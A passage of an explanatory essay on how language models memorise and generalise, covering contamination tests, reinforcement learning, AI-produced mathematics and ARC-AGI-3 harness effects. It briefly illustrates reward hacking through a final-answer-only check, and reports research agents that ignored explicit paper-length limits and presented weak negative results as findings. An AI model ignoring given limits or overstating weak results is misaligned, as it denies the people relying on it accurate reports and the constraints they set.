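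In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) found that generalisation came before memorisation. They invented a language with 60 tokens in six groups of ten, and a grammar that allows two million strings. A model that had learned the grammar perfectly but memorised no strings would need log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.9 bits to encode each string. A model that needs fewer bits for a training string must have stored something about that string. Early in training, the number of bits needed fell towards 20.9 for both training strings and new ones. In the larger networks, it later fell below 20.9 for training strings and rose for new ones.

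The two results conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues compared datasets of different sizes after long training, whereas Wang and colleagues followed each network throughout its training. A network could generalise early and lose the ability later, and researchers who measured it only at the end would miss the early generalisation. Whether a network memorises or generalises first also depends on the task, since the modular addition network memorised first.

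### What counts as proof of memorisation

A model can reproduce a training passage without having stored it, because the passage may be easy to predict or the prompt may contain it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the probability a model gives to training passages with the probability it gives to similar passages it can't have seen. A training passage's probability counts as evidence of memorisation only if it is clearly higher than that of the unseen passages.

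Researchers gave OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training text is public, the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, half from before its training cutoff and half from after. They then checked whether the model continued each passage word for word.

| Length of continuation | Passages from the training text | Later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

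Predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the ten-token matches, all of which would look like memorisation without the comparison. The only 50-token match among the later passages was text that the model had probably seen.

The researchers paired each of four books with a later book by the same author. They removed quotations from older works, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in the Hunger Games prequel *Sunrise on the Reaping*. For every position in a book, they then calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would continue 50 given tokens with exactly the next 50. They used the highest probability in each later book as the threshold for the earlier one.

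The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. They are so small because each is a product of 50 token probabilities, and 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average of 0.38 per token. Passages above the threshold covered 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

Much of this text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 per cent chance of producing it. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the model could reproduce 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, and at least 18.7 per cent with small differences. Each attempt starts from the book's actual preceding text, so the model is not writing out the book from its first line.

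Bestsellers probably appear many times in web text, as copies and quotations, so a model can store much of these books even though it has little room for an average page. Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from their text. With large datasets, their models completed training passages no more often than new ones, and the researchers attribute all such completions to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that some of the supposedly new passages may have had near-copies in the training text, and that even if one method finds no memorisation, another might.

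### Learning how to memorise

Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorise a text. To test whether this is only because they model language better, Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, some of which occurred far more often than others. The strings had no structure to learn, but larger networks still memorised them after fewer repetitions.

After 40,000 training steps, the researchers replaced all the strings with new random ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single presentation.

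The networks had learned a reusable way to store strings. Attention provided a code that identified each string from its first bits, and the feed-forward layers stored the strings. When the researchers put the old feed-forward layers back into the retrained network, it recalled some of the old strings again. A network can therefore learn a general method of storing particular examples, so storage and general rules are not strict alternatives. The experiment used small networks and random bits, so it is still unclear how strong the effect is in ordinary language.

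### Which documents an answer depends on

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For every question, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the model's answer.

Removing a document, retraining the model and comparing the answer's probability before and after would measure the document's influence exactly. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Training on a document shifts the model's parameters in some direction. The method calculates how much a small shift in that direction would raise or lower the answer's probability, correcting for the effect of the other training text. In a check on a smaller task, retraining without the documents estimated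 to be most influential reduced accuracy more than retraining without random ones.

The table shows how often the answer itself appeared in the 500 most influential documents.

| Model | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

One arithmetic question asked for (7 − 4) × 7. Ruis and colleagues counted the answer as found even if "7 − 4 = 3" and "3 × 7 = 21" were in separate documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, answers to individual steps appeared in the 5 million documents but not among the 500 most influential.

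The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to solve the same kind of problem with different numbers. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included explanations or code for calculating slopes for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. This fits the Engram experiments, in which switching off the stored tables harmed factual recall much more than it harmed reading.

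The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text, so the most influential documents for mathematics could be rare ones that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the relevance of the documents they found supports their view. Their analysis also left out the effects of fine-tuning and treated attention as fixed. The results are good evidence that the models don't retrieve stored answers on these tasks. They don't show whether the models use an exact procedure or a collection of heuristics, because a model could learn either from many worked examples.

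### Test questions in the training data

Many published tests are on the web, so models may have trained on the questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. If the training text is public, researchers can search it for the test questions. Otherwise, they can search the web for the questions, check whether a model assigns the right answer an unusually high probability, hide part of a question and ask the model to restore it, or reword the question and see whether accuracy falls.

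Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used several of these methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. A web search found substantial parts of the question together with the correct answer for 13.8 per cent of 513 questions. They also had GPT-4o reword 100 questions, first by paraphrasing them and then by describing people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy for six models was 61.5 per cent on the originals, 56.4 per cent on the paraphrases and 54.5 per cent on the indirect versions.

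The drop of 7 points is weak evidence of memorisation, because indirect descriptions may be harder and GPT-4o may have changed the meaning of some questions. Two of the six models did better on the paraphrases than on the originals. The paper's results by subject imply a drop of 11.5 points, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29 per cent of the originals right, close to chance with four options, so the program that read its answers may have failed.

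In the test with hidden text, the models restored a missing word from the question in 47 per cent of cases. Reddy M and Karmakar compare this with random guessing from a whole vocabulary, but somebody who had never seen the question could often guess the word from the rest of the sentence. The models also restored a hidden wrong option exactly in 14 per cent of cases, which is better evidence because a wrong option is harder to guess. The standard of Cooper and colleagues would require comparing both results with results on similar questions written after the models' training.

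### Tests that stored answers cannot pass

Instead of looking for contamination, a tester can choose questions to which a model can't have stored the answers.

- **Random questions from a very large set.** By the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B has one bit of storage for about every 350,000 of the pairs of numbers that fit an eight-digit calculator. If it adds random pairs correctly, it must be using something more general than a list of answers.
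- **Questions written after training.** The tester should mix them with older questions of the same difficulty. If the model does better on the older ones, the difference is an estimate of how much contamination helps.
- **Familiar questions under a changed rule.** A model that relies on stored base-10 answers will write 94 for 36 + 58 even when the question asks for base 9, so the error itself shows where the answer came from.
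- **Problems that nobody has solved.** These require a reliable way to check the solution, such as a program that verifies proofs, and a search to make sure that nobody had already published one.

A model could still pass many of these tests with partial rules that work for most inputs. To detect a partial rule, the tester needs questions on which it and the full rule give different answers, such as nearly identical sums that need different carries.

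## What a mechanism does and does not show about capability

Three common arguments draw conclusions about what a language model can do from how it works. Each starts from something true about the model but also needs a premise that people usually leave unstated.

### "It only predicts the next word, so it cannot reason"

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. This output format does not determine how the model computes those probabilities. A program containing a calculator's circuit could output its sums as next-token predictions and still add correctly.

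The missing premise is that a system can predict text well without reasoning. This is true for some text, since counting alone can complete "educated at Tr", but it is much less plausible for the last line of a new proof. To support the premise, someone would have to name tasks that clearly require reasoning and show that a predictor known not to reason, such as an n-gram program, does about as well on them as a trained language model.

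Good prediction also doesn't prove that a model is reasoning. A Connect 4 program that picks columns at random nearly always makes a legal move without tracking anything about the game.

### "It has learned an algorithm, so it will be right on every input"

The small network that adds with a modulus of 113 learned a rule for its whole domain, and researchers could confirm its answers because there are only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. In a larger domain, finding such a rule shows that a network will always answer correctly only if the rule covers every input, the network carries it out exactly, and nothing else in the network outweighs it.

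Suppose a network has a flawless adding circuit that gives 95 a score of 5 after "36+59=". The network has also stored an often-copied misprint, "36+59=94", which gives 94 a score of 6. If no other token scores highly, 95 gets a probability of only 27 per cent. Finding the adding circuit would not reveal this error. Ruling out such errors requires a test of every input or a proof that covers the whole network, including the parts outside the circuit.

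### "It is a computer program, so it does what its makers specified"

The software that runs a language model does what its programmers specified, but the model's answers depend on parameters set during training. The argument therefore works only if the makers specified the behaviour as well as the arithmetic, as they do for a calculator.

The makers of a network specify a target, such as a low loss or a high reward, and the target may not match what they want. Suppose a program rewards a model for simplifying fractions correctly but checks only the final answer. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right, and earns the full reward. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, which is wrong. To show that a network does what its makers want, they would need a written description of the behaviour and evidence that the network follows it on inputs unlike those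 in training.

### Training for reward

Reinforcement learning changes what the parameters are fitted to. Suppose a corpus contains "36+59=94" three times as often as "36+59=95". A network trained to predict this corpus does best by giving 94 a probability of 0.75 and 95 a probability of 0.25. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives each of the network's own answers a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The network now does best by giving 95 a probability of 1, however rare that answer is in the corpus.

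The probabilities of a model trained this way no longer estimate how often text occurs. The model is still formally a Markov chain, because that result holds however the parameters were set, but it is no longer accurate to say that it draws the next word from those that followed similar contexts. The text still has some influence, since training starts from a network fitted to text and developers sometimes penalize moving far from that network's probabilities. This may be why o1-preview still did better when the answer was a likely sentence.

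Reward also gives a weaker signal than text when the network rarely succeeds. The half-trained network in the earlier example gave the right answer, 95, a probability of 0.245. The table shows which way each kind of training moves the scores, averaged over the network's attempts for reward.

| Answer | Text that contains the right answer | Reward for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | +0.755 | +0.185 |
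| 85 | −0.665 | −0.163 |
| 83 | −0.090 | −0.022 |

Each number in the last column is the one beside it multiplied by 0.245. If the right answer's probability were one in a million, the changes would be almost zero, and in practice the network would never produce a correct attempt to reward.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

This weakness is central to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it had. Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts gives the right answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared how models did on several sets of mathematical problems before and after this training. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds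 of attempts.

For example, a hypothetical model solves an easy problem in 30 per cent of attempts and a hard one in 2 per cent before training. Afterwards, it solves the easy problem in 90 per cent of attempts but never solves the hard one.

| Attempts at each problem | Average pass@*k* before | Average pass@*k* after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly found that, on mathematical and other reasoning tasks, current methods mostly preserve rather than extend the range of problems a model can solve. It also notes that other researchers see this pattern only in fields where the original model was already well trained, and report large gains elsewhere.

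*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to this measure because a model given many attempts can reach the right answer through faulty working. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including it. When the researchers counted an attempt only if its working was also correct, the trained models did better than the base models for every number of attempts (*k*) they tried. This is a serious objection to the earlier comparisons, though the new measure depends on how reliably somebody can judge the working.

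A more recent paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), agrees that the standard method tends to stay within the original model's limits, because there is nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. It claims that training with a curriculum, a planned progression of problems, can take a model beyond those limits.

Training could enable a model to solve problems it almost never solved before without teaching it any new steps. If a hard problem takes six steps and a model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the hard problem in about 53 per cent of attempts.

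Studies of the network's parts are consistent with either reading. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes attention heads that emerge during this later training, but it also cites evidence that reinforcement learning mostly activates or rearranges abilities the model already had.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. Since every token has some chance of being chosen, even a small, old model would eventually write any proof if it had unlimited attempts. Saying that a model "already could" solve a problem therefore means little without a limit on the number of attempts. The relevant limit depends on the system around the model. One success in a thousand attempts is useful if a program can recognise a correct answer, but a person who receives only one answer needs it to be right.

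The evidence favours the view that the standard method of reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities reliable. It gives no good reason to think that all reinforcement learning has this limit.

### Research mathematics

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results on open problems from an unreleased model. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). It released 722 manuscripts on 372 of them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372. That is about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those posed.

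Some of the results have not held up. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders see the limits of its abilities.

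About 42 per cent of the main results come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean check is much stronger evidence than a fluent manuscript, but it covers only the statement and proof written in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

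GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading released model, was given a wrong proof that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1. Asked to turn this argument into Lean, Astra used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the result because the theorem was true and the new proof was valid, but the original proof was still wrong.

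They found similar differences in OpenAI's best-known result, a solution announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean estimate needs five, so Lean has verified a weaker claim there. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have produced two different proofs.

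If the statements in the checked proofs match the original problems, the proofs are strong evidence that next-word predictors can reason, because no published solution existed for the model to have stored. The model may still have combined known methods, as mathematicians do. For example, Leech and colleagues mention a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function whose stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

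How much of this can be credited to the model varies. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with the mathematical arguments for ten results announced in August, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the Navier–Stokes system ran about 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours, and a second model then spent 17 hours on the Lean version. By contrast, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a single model can do.

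OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports that Lean confirmed them. But one result, about Yang–Mills theory, is not yet useful as evidence because OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists reviews it. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

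### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. The table compares two OpenAI models and two versions of the "harness", the software that connects a model to the games. The Astra figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figure is from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

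| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Provider Adapter | 98.6% |

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the adapter at a lower effort setting, and many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, and the remaining 36 points in the table come from the harness. Sol also benefited from such software, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes.

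Neither harness measures the network alone, because a network that only outputs token probabilities needs other software to play a game. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions and the other harness to measure how well a model performs with its developer's tools.

Astra's notes recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a compact shorthand that it developed during play. The notes look like a model of the game. They are better evidence than Claude's description of how it added 36 and 59, because they were part of the input for Astra's later moves, whereas Claude gave its description after the calculation. Researchers could test how much Astra relied on the notes by changing one recorded rule and checking whether its next moves followed the false rule, as they did with discs in Othello-GPT.

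With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so it was not solving them by trying everything. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize considers the results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work without this kind of definite goal. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results.

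The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with research directions much like those of the original authors, but dismissed these directions after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They spent less than half of the budget for model use and ignored explicit limits on the length of the papers. Their disregard for the length limits is a counterexample to the idea that a program does what somebody specifies.

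The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work they were grading. A repeat on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, had nearly all the same faults, so the harness probably wasn't their main cause. Both models are older than Astra, and the result may not hold for newer models.

The contrast with mathematics and games may arise because a program can check a proof or a completed level, which lets developers reward success directly, while no program can decide whether a research question has been answered well. But missing feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the agents obtained dozens of AI reviews. None recommended acceptance, and many identified the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

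### What the three views would predict

The table lists what each view of language models implies we should expect on these tasks. The views' supporters did not publish these expectations as forecasts.

| View | Unsolved mathematics | Unfamiliar games | Open-ended research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large Markov generator | Success only close to published proofs | Failure unless similar games were in the training text | Fluent papers with little substance |
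| A model of what produced the text | Success if training captured how mathematicians find proofs | Success if it can form a model of a new game | Weakness in choices that papers rarely record, such as when to abandon an idea |
| Many partial rules | Uneven success, with slips in long proofs | Failure where the rules differ most from familiar ones | Success at routine parts and failure at unusual ones |

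The first view fits the evidence worst. It explains the rejected papers but not the unsolved problems or the games, at least if "similar contexts" has its ordinary meaning. The second view fits the games best. The third explains why a model that proves new theorems also makes sign errors and fails at most of the problems it receives, but it does not predict nearly perfect scores on unfamiliar games.

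None of these results cleanly tests the three views, because the views concern networks fitted to text, while the recent systems add reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and software that stores notes. A system can also succeed with an unreliable network if it makes many attempts and checks them well.

### Checking a rule, a table and a network

The three machines need different kinds of checks. The proof from 200 cases covers a calculator's sums of any length. A person can check a Markov text generator by reading its table and tracing each entry to the lines of the corpus it came from.

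A network's parameters can't be read this way, so researchers mostly rely on tests. If a network answers *n* randomly chosen questions correctly, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such questions is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 correct sums, the limit is 0.03 per cent, which still allows three trillion wrong answers across the 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers that an eight-digit calculator accepts. The limit also applies only to questions chosen in the same way, and users may ask harder ones.

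Circuit analysis can make testing more efficient by showing where errors are likely, as the account of how Qwen3-4B carries digits does. Tests are still necessary because researchers have explained only parts of large networks.

Another option is to check each answer. Lean's checker is a hand-specified algorithm, so a proof that passes is equally trustworthy whether a person, a network or a random text generator wrote it. This works only for questions that somebody can state exactly.

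### The Pentium division fault

Hand-specified machines also fail. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced errors in some of his computer's divisions to its Intel Pentium processor. When the processor divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for example, it gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

The Pentium divided much as people do on paper, one digit at a time, but in base 4 and with digits from −2 to 2. At each step it used the leading bits of the divisor and current remainder to look up the next digit in a table. Because of a mistake in preparing the table for the chip, five entries contained 0 instead of 2. Later steps could use negative digits to compensate for a digit that was slightly too large, but a 0 in place of a 2 left a remainder too big for later digits to correct.

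Intel estimated that a random division would give a wrong result about once in nine billion times. Ten thousand random tests would have had about one chance in 900,000 of finding the fault. Because the division method was correct, engineers could calculate the right value for every entry in the table and compare it with the value on the chip. They could also work out which divisions could reach the five bad entries. Intel filled in the entries, replaced chips for customers who asked, and took a charge of $475 million. Chip makers have since used proof-checking programs, similar to Lean, to verify division circuits before production.

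When a network gets a sum wrong, there is no list of correct parameter values to check it against. Developers can train it on more sums of that kind, or researchers can alter the components that seem responsible. Either change may also affect other answers, so they have to retest the sums the network used to get right.
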